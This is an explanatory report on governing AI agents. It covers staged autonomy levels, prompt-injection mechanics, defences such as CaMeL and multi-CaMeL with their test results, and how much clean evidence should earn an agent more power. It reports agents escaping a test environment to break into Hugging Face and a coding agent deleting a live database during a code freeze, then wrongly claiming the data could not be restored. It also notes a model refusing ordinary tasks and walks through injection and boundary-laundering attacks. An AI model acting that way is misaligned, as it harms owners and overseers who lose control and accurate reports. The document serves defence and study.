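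| Weber and Taneja | The agent observes, drafts, acts with approval, then acts alone | A person, if the evidence is good enough; demotion is automatic | Partly; observing is separate, but planning and drafting are not |
| *AI-GRACE* | The agent retrieves, recommends, acts with approval, then acts within a mandate | Someone accountable who accepts the remaining risk | Mostly, in its first three levels |
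| *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* | The agent gains rights to use tools, then to act, then to delegate | The organisation chooses for each type of task, weighing expected harm against the cost of review | Mostly, but planning is not a separate right |
| *Soei* | The agent suggests code, edits it, works with other agents, then deploys it | Test results, which can also demote it automatically | No, it grades coding work and its review |
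| FedScoop | The agent advises, takes reversible actions, then takes consequential ones | Contracting and technology officials | Partly; action is separate, but reading, analysing and proposing go together |

*An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) proposes a scheme for software teams that includes the authority to start a task, a power that is easy to overlook. An agent that pays an invoice when a clerk clicks a button takes the same action as one that pays whenever an invoice arrives by email. But in the second case, anyone who can email the company can start the agent.

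Some schemes put advice before action, but *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* puts action first. At Level 1, a computer runs narrow, routine scripts when a person starts them. It doesn't recommend anything until Level 2.

### Paying an invoice

Suppose, for example, that a manufacturer orders 500 boxes at $8 each. The warehouse records that 500 arrived, but the supplier bills for 600, or $4,800. The company wants an agent to help, and follows the five levels of *AI-GRACE*.

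At Level 0 (assist), the agent finds the order, the delivery record and the invoice and puts them side by side. A clerk notices that the company would be paying for 100 boxes it didn't receive. The agent needs to read the mailbox and the company's records but needs no access to the bank. The company still has to protect what the agent reads, including suppliers' prices and account numbers.

At Level 1 (recommend), the agent suggests paying $4,000 and asking the supplier about the other 100 boxes. The clerk decides what to do and makes the payment. The agent now plans as well as reads, but it needs no new tools, so the company could reach this level without noticing if someone asks the Level 0 assistant, "Should we pay this?" and it answers. To keep the levels separate, the company has to tell its staff what the agent is for, as well as restrict its tools.

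At Level 2 (act with approval), the agent can look things up and fill in the payment form on its own, but it needs the clerk's approval to send the payment. The approval screen should show the supplier's account number from the company's own records, because a common fraud is to send a genuine-looking invoice with a different account number. If the agent copies the number from the invoice, the clerk may approve a payment to a thief. It would also help if the bank required the clerk's approval, so that the agent couldn't send the money without it even if the company's own software failed.

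At Level 3 (bounded autonomous), the agent pays some invoices without asking. The company might let it pay only existing suppliers whose account numbers haven't changed, and only when the invoice matches the order and delivery, up to $5,000 per payment and $20,000 per day. The invoice for 600 boxes doesn't match the delivery, so the agent must refer it to the clerk. The daily limit matters because a fault could make the agent pay the same $4,000 invoice repeatedly, with each payment under the $5,000 limit.

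The NCSC's advice about office hours can help limit losses. If a fault begins on Saturday morning and nobody checks the payments until Monday, the agent could lose $40,000. If it works only when the clerks do, and they review its payments each afternoon, it could lose at most $20,000.

There may also be a gap between authorising a payment and sending it. Suppose the agent schedules a payment on Monday for Friday, and on Wednesday the supplier warns that someone has hacked its email. The company withdraws the agent's authority to pay that supplier, but the payment is already in the queue. ACCA deals with this by attaching a version number to each authorisation. If the agent's authority changes before the payment goes out, the numbers no longer match and the system rejects the payment. The joint guide similarly warns against checking permissions only when a system starts up.

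At Level 4 (high-authority autonomous), the agent manages supplier payments as a whole. It could decide when to pay each bill, settle disputes and work with a purchasing agent, while people supervise the overall results. Some mistakes would then not show up in any single payment. For example, the agent might pay every bill early to collect a 2% discount and leave too little cash for wages. The company would need a minimum bank balance as well as limits on payments. It also shouldn't let the two agents together order goods, confirm their arrival and pay for them, since it wouldn't let one employee do all three.

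The first promotion lets the agent plan, and the second lets it act. The third removes the need for a person's approval, and the fourth widens the agent's job. The company can make these changes for some invoices before others. For example, it could let the agent pay small electricity bills at Level 3 while keeping it at Level 1 for all new suppliers.

*AI-GRACE* allows an agent to be promoted only if it has a good record, the law and the company's contracts and policies permit it, and someone accountable accepts the remaining risk. For invoices, that person might be the finance director. Even at Level 4, the agent can't expand its own privileges.

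The six agencies would probably want this company to stop at Level 2, or to allow Level 3 only for very small payments. They recommend human approval before any high-impact action, and they warn about a purchasing agent whose broad access lets an attacker approve payments. Such an attack may take longer to discover because the records show a trusted agent making the payments.

### Evidence from use

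There is little evidence that any of these staged schemes works. Weber and Taneja tested part of their system by having one language model answer 40 to 60 questions in each condition and another score the answers from 0 to 1. The average score rose from 0.717 to 0.957 after the system received material on an expert's methods. It fell to 0.930 when the questions switched to a new topic, then returned to 0.957 after a change of technique.

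The small fall in the average hid a larger problem, because the score for giving a clear, realistic next step had dropped to 0.770. This supports Weber and Taneja's decision to measure several qualities separately. But a language model gave the scores before any person had checked the answers, and the researchers report no confidence intervals. Both work for Pheo, a company with an interest in the approach. The test also didn't involve promoting an agent from one level to another, so it can't show whether their promotion rules lead to safer work.

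Mehdi Shajari tested the ACCA software on a trading agent connected to a simulated broker. The tests included reducing and restoring the agent's authority and blocking orders with outdated authorisation. They provide evidence that the mechanism can work in one setting, but Shajari doesn't claim that it prevents harm in others. The customer email agent in *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* is an illustration, not a deployed system. ExxonMobil runs real systems at different levels of its own scale, but there has been no wider evaluation yet.

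Interviews with practitioners in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) show that other companies already give agents different authority for different tasks. One organisation lets agents analyse and modernise old software autonomously, but people keep control of important decisions about its architecture. A carmaking project gives AI little authority over the design of the whole system, more over building components, and a growing amount over rewriting individual modules. This fits Weber and Taneja's idea of a level for each skill, but it doesn't show that these companies promoted their agents in stages, or that their agents cause less harm as a result.

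### Should anyone build the top level?

Feng and colleagues acknowledge that some researchers argue nobody should develop fully autonomous agents. The invoice example shows why one might think so. At Level 2 the clerk still sees every payment before the money leaves the account, but a person would see fewer mistakes in time to stop them at Levels 3 and 4, and none with full autonomy. It also becomes harder to say who is responsible for a bad payment that nobody chose to make.

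Feng and colleagues reply that autonomy is a design decision and doesn't have to increase with capability. A developer can build a very capable agent that still consults its user before every action. Developers can also choose not to build the highest level of autonomy. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks full autonomy is inevitable, but it doesn't show that full autonomy would be safe.

The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because the top level of a scale often isn't full autonomy. *AI-GRACE* keeps all activity within limits and under supervision even at Level 4. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of such scales, states that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation, although many scales include them.

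However, an agent can end up with more autonomy than its developer chose. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability exceeded the authority they had been given, escaping their test environment and breaking into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. FedScoop reports that the agents took roughly 17,600 actions over several days and kept finding new routes as defenders closed old ones. A chosen level of autonomy holds only if the agent can't get around it, so an owner has to enforce that level with limits on the agent's network access and credentials.

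Feng and colleagues also propose that an independent body issue certificates stating an agent's level of autonomy. A certificate could help a buyer compare agents, but it would cover only the version tested. The agent might behave differently after a model update or with a new tool, and need another test.

A ban on full autonomy would also be hard to apply, because people could disagree about whether an agent with a spending limit and a screen that people rarely watch is fully autonomous. Banning particular actions is easier. For example, the manufacturer could require a person to confirm every change to a supplier's account number by calling a phone number already on file, whatever level the agent has reached.

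## How does what an agent reads turn into action, and what stops it?

The manufacturer's invoice agent has to read documents that strangers write. If a document contains an instruction to pay a different account, the agent may follow it. An agent that can only read can do little to carry out such an instruction. Once it can also send, pay or delete, anyone whose text it reads may be able to use those powers.

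### One stream of text

A language model receives its owner's instructions, the user's request and the contents of every email or web page it opens as a single stream of text, and it predicts what comes next. ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks* quotes the UK's NCSC as explaining that the model does not distinguish between data and instructions, because "there is only ever 'next token'" (a token is a fragment of text). Willison (2025) writes in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that there is no known reliable way to make a model follow instructions in one kind of text and treat another kind only as data.

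Prompt injection exploits this weakness. The user can type the hostile instruction (direct injection), or somebody can plant it, without the user's knowledge, in material that the agent reads later (indirect injection).

Databases had a similar problem, called SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form could run as a command. Programmers can prevent it by sending the command and the data to the database separately. The NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* warns against expecting the same fix to work for prompt injection, because developers are trying to impose a distinction between commands and data on a technology that doesn't have one. The agency thinks prompt injection may never be completely preventable.

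How far a document can steer an agent depends partly on how much the user's request leaves open. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, sorted requests into three kinds, which would look like this for the invoice agent:

- **Fully specified:** "Pay $4,000 to this account." The request contains everything the agent needs.
- **Open details:** "Pay the attached invoice." The invoice supplies the amount and the account.
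- **Open action:** "Deal with everything in my inbox." The emails determine what the agent does.

A standard attack on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, with no defence in place, succeeded 87.5% of the time when the action was open, compared with 63.9% and 43.3% for the other two kinds. The rates depend heavily on the model, and the same attack succeeded only 0.3% of the time against Claude Haiku 4.5. But it makes sense that the rate was highest for open actions, because someone who asks an agent to deal with everything in an inbox lets anyone who knows the address influence what the agent does.

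### Three ingredients of a leak

An agent can leak private data if it has access to that data, reads untrusted content and has a way to send information out. Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". The untrusted content can contain an instruction to send the data out, which the agent follows using access its owner gave it. Each of the three capabilities may look reasonable to the manager who approves it, so the danger is easy to miss if different managers approve them at different times.

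Removing any one of the three prevents this kind of leak, but each removal costs the invoice agent something:

| What the owner removes | What the agent can still do | What it can no longer do |
|---|---|---|
| Private data | Read invoices and write to suppliers | Compare an invoice with the order |
| Untrusted content | Report on the company's own orders | Read the invoices |
| A way to send data out | Compare invoices with orders for a clerk | Write to suppliers |

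The last option would suit most companies, since a clerk can write to suppliers. But it is harder than it looks, because even a request for a web page can carry private data in its address.

The trifecta also covers only data leaks. If an agent can make payments, delete files or change anything else, a hostile instruction can lead it to do harm even when it has no access to private data and can't send messages.

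### From one agent to the next

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent's work as a loop in which it plans, acts, observes the result and repeats. A sentence the agent reads when observing can therefore influence every later plan. When agents work together, each observes the previous one's output, so the sentence can also pass from one agent to another.

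The Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors give an invented example of a system with tightly coupled planning, retrieval and execution agents. It breaks down in stages:

1. A small flaw in coordination makes the agents plan the same work repeatedly and hand each other vague tasks.
2. The extra messages and tool calls strain the system's resources.
3. Some agents partly fail and make up results, which other agents accept as true.
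4. One agent picks a malicious or badly configured tool, and the tool's reply contains harmful instructions.
5. These instructions compromise another agent. Because the agents trust each other, false information spreads and sensitive documents are exposed.

Problems can start without an attacker and grow quickly. If every failed task led to two new ones, and those failed too, a single failure would become 1,024 tasks after ten rounds. This is the combination of tight coupling and complex interaction that Perrow described in industrial systems, here occurring in software.

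A limit on how many times agents may pass on a task would end the loop early. The agencies recommend a similar limit on resources, which interrupts long-running tasks. They also want strict controls on each handoff, so that a check can catch a made-up result before another agent relies on it. For example, if the retrieval agent reports that 500 boxes arrived, the software could look up the delivery record itself before the execution agent pays.

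It can also be hard to find the cause afterwards. In another of the agencies' examples, several agents approve a payment that turns out to be wrong. Each agent made part of the decision and each log records part of what happened, so the company struggles to say which agent or design choice was at fault.

A company that runs all the agents can change them. Reid and colleagues point out that this gets harder when agents from several organisations work together under agreed rules, and harder still on the open internet, where no one is in charge. The manufacturer can limit handoffs among its own agents, but it can't check how a supplier's agent handles what it reads.

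### A deletion with no attacker

Agents can also do serious damage when nobody tricks them. In July 2025, SaaStr, a company that runs events for software founders, was building an application with a coding agent from Replit. According to *Authorization you build*, a set of UT Austin course slides, SaaStr had repeatedly told the agent that the code was frozen, which meant it should change nothing. On the ninth day, the agent nevertheless ran a command that erased the records of about 1,200 executives and 1,200 companies from the live database.

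The agent then reported that nobody could restore the data, but the restoration worked. An owner who had believed the report might have given up on recoverable data.

SaaStr's freeze on changes existed only in the agent's written instructions. The agent could still change the live database because a single set of credentials gave it access to both that database and the test one. Nobody saw the exact command before it ran.

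### Fewer rights, checked every time

Under the principle of least privilege, the agent would have had credentials only for the test database, so the same command would have destroyed nothing of value. The Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors also recommend credentials that expire when the job ends, and extra rights that last only as long as the subtask that needs them.

Least privilege limits the access an owner grants, but an agent may find access that nobody meant to give it, as the agents that broke into Hugging Face did. The owner therefore also has to test whether an agent can get past the limits on network access.

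Least privilege also doesn't help much when an attacker wants the agent to do something its job requires. An agent that pays invoices, for example, has to be able to make payments. Security engineers use the term "confused deputy" for a trusted program that uses its own rights for someone who doesn't have them. The insider who got an update agent to delete the firewall logs exploited one. The NCSC describes language models as "inherently confusable", which suggests owners should plan for this failure.

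One remedy is to check the rights of both the agent and the person asking. If an intern asks an agent for the salary file, the system should refuse unless the intern could open it without the agent's help. This works when the request comes from a known person. In an indirect prompt injection, though, the clerk who started the task may be entitled to pay invoices, and the hostile instruction comes from the invoice, so the system would also need to track where each part of a proposed payment came from.

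Checks also have to happen at the right time. In another of the agencies' invented examples, a customer support agent uses another company's scheduling component, which gets broad access when the system starts up. An attacker takes over the component. The agent still relies on the permissions it stored at the start, so it makes sensitive account changes that should each have needed a new check. The attacker then moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds. If the system had checked every call, it could have refused the account changes as soon as someone withdrew the component's access.

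After a person approves an action, its details can change before the agent carries it out. The UT Austin slides describe a tool that is ready to publish grades for 120 students. A teacher approves, and then one score changes. To catch this, the software computes a digital fingerprint of the grades and recipients that the teacher saw. It computes the fingerprint again just before publishing, and refuses to publish if the two differ. The approval also expires after 15 minutes and works only once. Afterwards the software records what changed, so that nobody has to rely on the agent's account. Such a record could have helped SaaStr check its agent's claim that the data was gone.

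### Why not filter out hostile text?

A simpler idea is to scan everything the agent reads and remove anything that looks like an instruction. Willison thinks a filter that catches 99% of attacks is a failure, because attackers will look for the other 1%. If an attacker sent 500 different emails and each had an independent 1% chance of getting through, there would be a 99.3% chance that at least one got through.

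Ma and colleagues showed how much a filter's score can depend on the test. PIGuard, a filter built to detect injections, stopped every standard attack on GPT-4o-mini. The researchers then had another language model rewrite the attacks up to six times, telling it only how often each version had succeeded, and the attacks' success rate rose from zero to 28%. The filter also removed harmless text that agents needed, so they completed a quarter to a half fewer ordinary tasks.

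Filters can still be useful as one layer of defense, because they stop careless attackers with little effort. But a company that lets an agent make payments because its filter scored 100% on a fixed set of attacks has much weaker evidence of safety than it thinks.

### Keeping the planner away from the data

Another approach is to accept that some hostile text will get through and limit what it can do. With the separate "Reader" and "Actuator" that the Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors suggest, a hijacked reader couldn't pay anyone. They also suggest an "Orchestrator", which in the invoice example would decide what to do with the reader's results. However, if the reader passed it a summary as ordinary text, the summary could include the hostile sentence, which the orchestrator might follow.

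In 2023 Willison proposed closing this gap with the Dual LLM pattern. One language model plans and can use tools but never sees untrusted text. A second model, which has no tools, reads that text. The planner refers to the second model's results only by labels, such as "email summary 1", so it can pass them on without seeing what they contain.

Researchers at Google DeepMind later found a flaw. Suppose a user asks an agent to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and says the meeting notes contain Bob's email address and the document's name. The planner correctly decides to find the notes, extract both details, fetch the document and send it. But if an attacker has edited the notes, the reader may return the attacker's address, and the agent would then send the document to the wrong person while following every step of the plan.

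DeepMind's system, CaMeL, keeps the two models and adds a check on where information comes from. For Bob's document, it works like this:

1. The planner receives the user's request and writes the plan as a short computer program.
2. Separate software, called an interpreter, runs the program and opens the meeting notes.
3. The reader extracts the address and the document's name, each in a fixed format.
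4. The interpreter records that both came from the notes, which may not be trustworthy.
5. Before sending, the interpreter applies the owner's rules. If Bob's address is already on a trusted list, it sends the document, and if not, it asks the user.

A sentence in the notes such as "also delete this folder" has no effect, because the program contains no step that deletes anything. The rules in step 5 may also block the false address, because they take into account where it came from. Neither protection depends on a language model recognising an attack.

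CaMeL splits the powers to plan and read, which one model normally holds, between a planner that has no access to untrusted data and a reader that can't act on what it reads. An owner could therefore let the reader see more documents without letting those documents add steps to the plan. A company could also keep its documents private from whoever hosts the planner by running a small reader on its own computers.

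### Test results and costs

Most tests of CaMeL use AgentDojo, a set of 97 ordinary tasks and 35 attackers' goals in simulated office, banking, messaging and travel software. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), summarising the original result, reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks with comparable performance on the tasks.

Later tests confirm CaMeL's security but find a larger drop in completed tasks. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that none of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but that it completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks. SecureClaw, the competing system the paper introduces, completed 59. Adapting CaMeL to the test may explain some of that gap. Ma and colleagues compared ten defences on five models and found CaMeL the most effective overall, but it also caused the largest drop in completed tasks on four of the models.

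CaMeL also uses more computing. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) measured 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens for the median task, which raises costs because providers charge by the token. *ToolFence* (2026) found CaMeL significantly slower than lightweight defences.

CaMeL loses tasks mainly because its planner must commit to a plan before it has seen any data. An ordinary agent that opens a file and finds it needs another can open that too, but CaMeL's planner must have foreseen the need. It can't handle "Do everything on my to-do list" in the usual way, because it never sees the list. Such open requests are also the most vulnerable to attack, so some of the lost tasks were never safe. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Willison, 2025) describes work by 11 researchers who recommend giving up some usefulness for security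 more generally, with designs that deliberately prevent agents from solving arbitrary tasks.

Planning ahead is even harder for an agent that works by viewing a screen and clicking. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapted CaMeL for such agents. An AgentDojo plan calls about five tools and has four branches (points where it can take different paths). The paper's plans for screen tasks averaged 41 calls and 40 branches, to allow for events such as pop-up windows and failed clicks. The protected agent used 1.88 times as many tokens as an unprotected one.

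The protected agent reportedly kept up to 57% of the performance of a leading model. Of 109 tasks that an agent using Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed without protection, the protected version completed 62 when allowed five attempts at each, and 31 (28%) on its first attempt. The 57% figure is more relevant for tasks that an agent can safely repeat, such as changing a font. For a task such as sending an email, the 28% figure is more relevant, because nobody can send five versions and keep only the best.

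### Several protected agents

Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) show in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* that a group of agents can be unsafe even when each agent is safe. They gave CaMeL to three agents: one that queried a database, one that sent messages, and an orchestrator that directed both. The user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to Julie on Slack. The database contained a hostile instruction to email the applicants' details to an outside address.

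The database agent and the orchestrator followed their original plans. But the orchestrator put the summary, including the hostile instruction, into its message to the third agent. That agent's planner treated the whole message as a request from its user, so the agent sent the details to Julie and to the outside address. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this "boundary laundering", because untrusted text becomes trusted when it passes from one agent to another.

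The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, gives each agent two separate channels. For example, the orchestrator writes "send the attached summary to Julie" in the instruction channel, and the summary travels in the data channel, which the next agent's planner can't see. The interpreter enforces the separation by blocking any instruction that depends on a tool's output.

They tested this on a version of AgentDojo that divides each job among several agents, with 949 attack attempts for each model. The table shows the share that succeeded:

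| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL on each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

Every attack that succeeded against individually protected agents used boundary laundering. The success rates are low, but an attacker can choose the method that works, and a company whose agents read thousands of emails a day would give them many chances.

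In the bottom rows, GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without this protection. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against concluding that the newest models no longer need it, because the attacks were fixed in advance and a large public competition found successful attacks on every leading model it tested. PIGuard also had a perfect score until the attacks changed. A model's own caution can also make it refuse ordinary tasks. Claude Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 even when there was no attack, perhaps because they resembled a security test.

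On a separate set of 112 industrial maintenance tasks, applying CaMeL to each agent lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2. For the two strongest models, the losses were 13.4 points and less than one point. The loss seems to be smaller for better planners, probably because their plans cover more of what could happen, so it may keep shrinking as models improve.

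Multi-CaMeL works only for agents arranged in a tree, where each one takes instructions from a single agent above it. Agents that share a memory or talk as equals would need another way to keep instructions and data apart. If one of the agents belongs to a supplier, the manufacturer has no interpreter inside it to enforce this separation.

### What still gets through

CaMeL stops untrusted text from adding steps to a plan, but false data can still make a correct plan produce the wrong result. Suppose the plan is to read the amount on an invoice and pay it if it is under $5,000, and an attacker changes the amount from $4,000 to $4,900. The interpreter records that the figure came from the invoice, but genuine figures come from invoices too, so a rule against paying such amounts would block all payments. The company has to compare the invoice with something the attacker can't edit, such as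 its own order and delivery records.

False data on a screen can also determine which branch of a plan an agent follows, which Foerster and colleagues call "branch steering". If the plan says to close any pop-up window, a misleading advertisement can cause the model reading the screen to report a pop-up that isn't there, and the agent's click then opens a malicious website. They tried comparing the screenshot with the page's underlying code and using a second model to check the first one's report, but some attacks got past both defenses.

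Rules like the one that protected Bob's document are hard to write for an agent that controls a computer through its screen. When an agent sends email through a tool, the interpreter can check the recipient against a list. A click has only a position, and the same click could close a window or delete a file. Owners who grant powers in stages therefore have good reason to start with named tools that each do one thing, and to allow general control of a mouse and keyboard much later.

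The interpreter can also lose track of where a value came from. Peters-Gill and colleagues acknowledge this problem, which other researchers had identified in CaMeL. Suppose a program sets a payment limit of $5,000 and lowers it to $500 if an email says the supplier is new. If the email doesn't mention this, the limit stays at $5,000. The interpreter may treat the $5,000 limit as trusted because the planner wrote it, although the email's author in effect chose it.

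*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) lists further gaps. CaMeL trusts the user's first request, so a user who pastes in text from a website may pass a hostile instruction to the planner. An attacker may also distort the answer that the agent shows to its user, leading the user to make a mistake that the agent was prevented from making. An outsider may be able to infer private information from the agent's behavior, such as whether it makes a certain request.

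Somebody has to write the rules and keep them up to date, and Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, says he has trouble with such policies himself. If the rules are too strict, the system keeps asking the user for permission, which leads to approval fatigue. Neither Peters-Gill and colleagues nor Foerster and colleagues used such rules in their tests, so their results don't show how well people would write them or how often the system would have to ask.

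CaMeL also does nothing about a planner that makes its own mistakes, so it wouldn't have saved SaaStr's records.

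## What evidence should earn an agent the next power, and what should take it away?

The manufacturer's invoice agent will sometimes make mistakes even if no hostile text ever reaches its planner. The company needs to know roughly how often this happens before it lets the agent pay bills without a clerk's approval. It can run the agent for a while without letting it act on its decisions, and count the mistakes. This takes more cases than most people expect, and it works better for some powers than for others.

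### Shadow mode

In shadow mode, the agent decides what it would pay on each of the clerk's invoices but sends nothing to the bank. The company later compares the agent's decisions with the clerk's.

*The Integrator Advantage* (2026), which offers smaller companies a 90-day plan for a first agent, calls shadow mode "the most important discipline". Shadow mode can expose missing data, fragile connections to other software and needless referrals to a person. It can also reveal corrections that employees make without telling anyone. For example, the clerk may know that one supplier always bills in the wrong currency and fix it by hand.

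A high rate of agreement can be misleading. Suppose 20 of 1,000 invoices contain errors. An agent that paid every invoice in full without checking would agree with a careful clerk 98% of the time but get every difficult case wrong. The company should score the difficult cases separately. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026) recommends several other measures, such as how often people override the agent, how often it declines to answer, and whether its performance is stable across shifts and teams. It sets no pass marks because they depend on the field.

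Shadow mode can't show how the world would have responded to the agent, because the agent's decisions never take effect. Suppose settling a supplier's account takes ten steps and the agent gets each step wrong 2% of the time. In shadow mode it starts every step from the clerk's correct work, so it scores 98%. Working alone, it would complete all ten steps correctly only 82% of the time. After an error, it would also be in a situation the clerk never created, so the records don't show what it would do next.

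Suppliers don't respond to a shadow agent either. Once they notice that the company pays bills under $5,000 without question, some may split a large inflated bill into several small ones. They have little reason to try this while a clerk still reads everything, so the agent could spend a year in shadow mode without seeing an example.

*From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026), a survey of agents that help run computer services, therefore recommends a further step called a "canary", in which the agent acts on a small share of live cases. Developers try this after replaying past incidents and then running the agent in shadow mode on live alerts. The agent should earn the power to act within fixed limits only after repeated good results in both shadow mode and the canary. The invoice agent's canary might cover only the bills from one electricity supplier, which are always under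 $200.

### How many clean trials are enough?

Suppose the company wants to be confident that the agent makes a wrong payment less than once in 1,000 invoices. If the true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance that n trials all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find how long a clean record has to be, set that chance to 5% and solve for n:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 ÷ p

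After n trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, so the company needs about 3,000 clean trials (2,995 by the exact formula). Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three. It works because ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is about −p when p is small.

If one payment goes wrong, the company needs more trials, about 4,740. At that number, the chance of at most one failure, (1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹, falls to 5%. If two go wrong, it needs about 6,300.

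It also has to choose the number of trials and permitted failures in advance. Suppose it aims for 2,995 clean trials but extends the test to 4,740 trials if one payment goes wrong. An agent with a failure rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 would then pass about 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

Taneja and Weber (2026), in *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action*, criticise the common rule that ten clean approvals are enough to let an agent act alone. Ten successes can't rule out a failure rate as high as 25.9%, so they are too few to tell a perfect agent from one that fails a quarter of the time. The 25.9% is an upper bound on the failure rate, not the probability that the eleventh action will fail.

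Good agents can also fail the test. An agent that fails an average of once in 10,000 trials has a tenth of the failure rate the company allows, but it still has about a one-in-four chance of failing at least once in 2,995 trials.

For rare and serious failures, the numbers become enormous. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to safety*, asked how far self-driving cars would have to travel to prove themselves. US drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so by the same formula a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it was no worse. With 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph, that would take about 12.5 years. Kalra and Paddock also calculated the miles needed for less serious events and for more demanding claims, all with 95% confidence:

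| What the company wants to show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than human drivers', if none occur | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| The rate is 20% lower than human drivers' | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

They concluded that companies can't prove their cars safe before release by test driving alone. Waymo's 220 million driverless miles are now close to the first figure in the table, but the company drove them after regulators had let it remove the driver, and such miles were meant to inform that decision.

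A company with thousands of invoices can measure common mistakes much sooner, but it has the same difficulty with rare disasters. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates how much a clean test should change an evaluator's mind. Suppose the evaluator thinks a model is equally likely to produce harmful output once in 100 tries or once in 200. By Kaur's formula, 520 trials without harmful output cut the probability of the worse rate from 50% to about 7%. If the two possible rates are once in 1,000 and once in 2,000, the same result cuts it only to about 44%.

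### Where the arithmetic breaks down

*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) warns that statistical certificates for agents hold only under assumptions that audits don't test. The failure-free test assumes that the trials are independent and that future work will resemble them.

An agent's tasks change, and handling 3,000 invoices from domestic suppliers without error is weak evidence that it will correctly handle the first one from abroad, which has a different currency and tax. To be as confident about foreign invoices, the company needs another 3,000 trials.

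Errors also tend to cluster. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) points out that each of an agent's steps depends on the earlier ones, so the steps aren't independent trials. Separate invoices may not be independent either. If all 3,000 come from 30 suppliers, each with its own layout, the company may in effect have tested only 30 layouts, and 30 trials without a failure can't rule out a failure rate of 9.5%.

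*Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (Singh, 2026) proves that no finite test can rule out an attacker who does nothing until the owner has approved the agent. Continued monitoring can limit the damage if the owner can still withdraw the approval. In one of Singh's experiments, such monitoring cut violations from 12 to about 4 per 24 assigned tasks, although the agent also carried out fewer tasks.

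### A promotion rule with a formula

Weber and Taneja, the same two researchers who criticised the rule of ten approvals, give a precise promotion rule in *The Digital Apprentice*. Their system divides an agent's work on one skill into windows of equal size and calculates a correction rate for each:

ρ = outputs that needed a person's correction ÷ outputs in the window

It promotes the agent only if all of these hold:

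- ρ now < ρ three windows ago
- ρ now ≤ a set limit
- enough outputs reach a set quality score (if the organisation has a validated way to score them)
- a person has authorised the promotion

Suppose the agent drafts letters to suppliers, with 100 letters in each window and a limit of 5% on the share that need correcting. The clerk corrects 12 letters in the first window, then 9, 6 and 4 in the next three. The latest rate, 4%, is below both the limit and the 12% of three windows earlier. If the letters also score well enough, the finance director can sign.

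The system withdraws the power automatically, without a signature, if the correction rate rises above a second limit or the agent's work becomes too unfamiliar. To get the power back, the agent must meet all the conditions again, including a new authorisation. It makes sense to require a signature only for promotion, because waiting a day to demote the agent could cost thousands of dollars, while waiting a day to promote it takes up some of the clerk's time.

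Under the first condition, an agent that needs two corrections in every window never qualifies because it has not improved. The agent that went from 12 corrections to 4 does qualify, although it makes twice as many mistakes. The company would do better to drop this condition for an agent whose correction rate is already low.

A window of 100 letters is also too small to support much confidence, because four corrections in 100 are compatible with a true correction rate of almost 9%.

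A low correction rate may also mean that the clerk has stopped reading carefully, so Weber and Taneja recommend planting errors, like the wrong doses at the water works. The company can then use the share of planted errors the clerk catches to estimate the true error rate. If the clerk catches 60% of them and corrects 3% of the real letters, the true rate is probably about 5%.

Once the agent is promoted to work alone, nobody routinely corrects its output, so the correction rate will fall however badly it performs. The demotion rule then depends on audits. If the agent makes 2,000 payments a month with an error rate of 2%, and the clerk audits 50 of them at random, the clerk would find only about one error a month, so the company should audit far more at first and cut back slowly.

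### Starting again after a failure

In *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action*, the same pair propose a simpler rule for agents that run commands on a computer. The agent needs a certain number of clean approvals in a row, and a single rejection resets the count to zero. The number depends on the failure rate that the owner will accept:

| Examples of actions | Acceptable failure rate | Clean approvals in a row | Average approvals needed to get there |
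|---|---|---|---|
| Edit documents and tests | 10% | 29 | 202 |
| Run ordinary commands | 5% | 59 | 392 |
| Change business logic | 2% | 149 | 965 |
| Delete data, use credentials, release software | None | Never | – |

The last row is a useful limit on the whole approach, because no clean record makes an irreversible action reversible.

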